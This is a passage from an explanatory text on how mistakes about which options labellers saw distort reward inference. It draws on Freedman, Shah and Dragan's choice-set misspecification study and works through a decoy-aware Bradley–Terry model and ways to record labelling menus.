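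Storing a label as a plain pair means assuming that the labeller saw only two answers. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot learns from people's choices but is wrong about the options they had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger one. If the robot treats both packets as options the shopper considered, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

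An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer flashy packaging or good value. A shopper who prefers flashy packaging would choose the expensive packet 80% of the time, and one who prefers value would choose it 20% of the time. If the shopper considered both packets and bought the expensive one, the robot should raise its probability that they prefer flashy packaging from 50% to 80%. But if the shopper noticed only the expensive packet, they would have bought it whatever their preference, so the probability should stay at 50%.

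Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which a person chose a path across a grid with patches of lava. A robot inferred the person's goals from this choice and then planned its own path. The researchers measured how much worse the robot's path was than it would have been if the robot had known the person's real options.

| Best path | The robot's mistake about the person's options | Average cost |
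|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Left some out | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | Added some | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| Not available to the person | Added some | 0.23 |
| Not available to the person | Left some out and added others | 2.06 |

In the last case, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person prefers. One simulated person had only bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Among the paths the robot treated as available, this was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

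Reducing a ranking to pairs most resembles the first row, where the harm was small. But the simulated person had fixed preferences and no context effects. Freedman and colleagues prove that mistakes about which options the person had cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from the real set and the assumed set, and if each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one. A context effect violates the first condition, because the person's choice between the same options changes with the set.

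### Recording and modelling the menu

The simplest remedy is to store the whole menu with each label, including the order and source of the answers. A developer has this information when the labeller sees the menu, but can't reconstruct it later from separate pairs. The developer can then check whether conflicting labels came from different menus before deleting any.

They can also estimate the menu's effect. For the 100 router menus, a simple extension of the Bradley–Terry formula adds one number, *d*, for the strength of a decoy:

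- With a muddled copy of A, the log-odds of A over B are *s*(A) − *s*(B) + *d*.
- With a muddled copy of B, the log-odds of A over B are *s*(A) − *s*(B) − *d*.

The counts in the table give log-odds of 1.10 for the first kind of menu and −0.85 for the second. If the two decoys are equally strong, the two equations give A a lead of 0.13 and each decoy a strength of 0.97. A should therefore beat B about 53% of the time without a decoy, although B won most of the pooled labels.

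With only 100 labels, the standard error of A's lead is about 0.23, so the developer couldn't yet be sure which reply was better. A real model could estimate *d* more precisely from many pairs of answers with similar decoys. But decoys may differ in strength between pairs, and a model that used one value of *d* for every pair could correct some labels too much and others too little.

The estimate also requires labels from more than one kind of menu. If every menu contained a muddled copy of B, the developer would have only the second equation. A lead of 0.13 for A and a decoy strength of 0.97 would then fit the labels as well as a lead of 0.85 for B and no decoy effect. More labels from the same kind of menu could not distinguish these explanations.

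A developer could measure the lead directly by showing some labellers only A and B. To limit the cost, the developer could do this for a random sample of pairs and use the results to estimate the decoys' effect on the rest. Alternatively, the developer could choose at random which reply gets a muddled copy. With equal numbers of each kind of menu and the same rates as in the table, A would win 52.5% of the pooled labels. The reward model would then score A slightly higher, even without information about the menus.

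After estimating *d*, the developer still has to decide whether to remove its effect, which depends on where the third replies came from. If the developer made them by damaging A or B, the reward model should learn only the lead. If they came from agents who knew the customers, the developer can instead add to the prompt what the third reply revealed, such as that the customer is a beginner. A reward model that scores answers one at a time could then learn to score B higher for beginners and A higher for experts.
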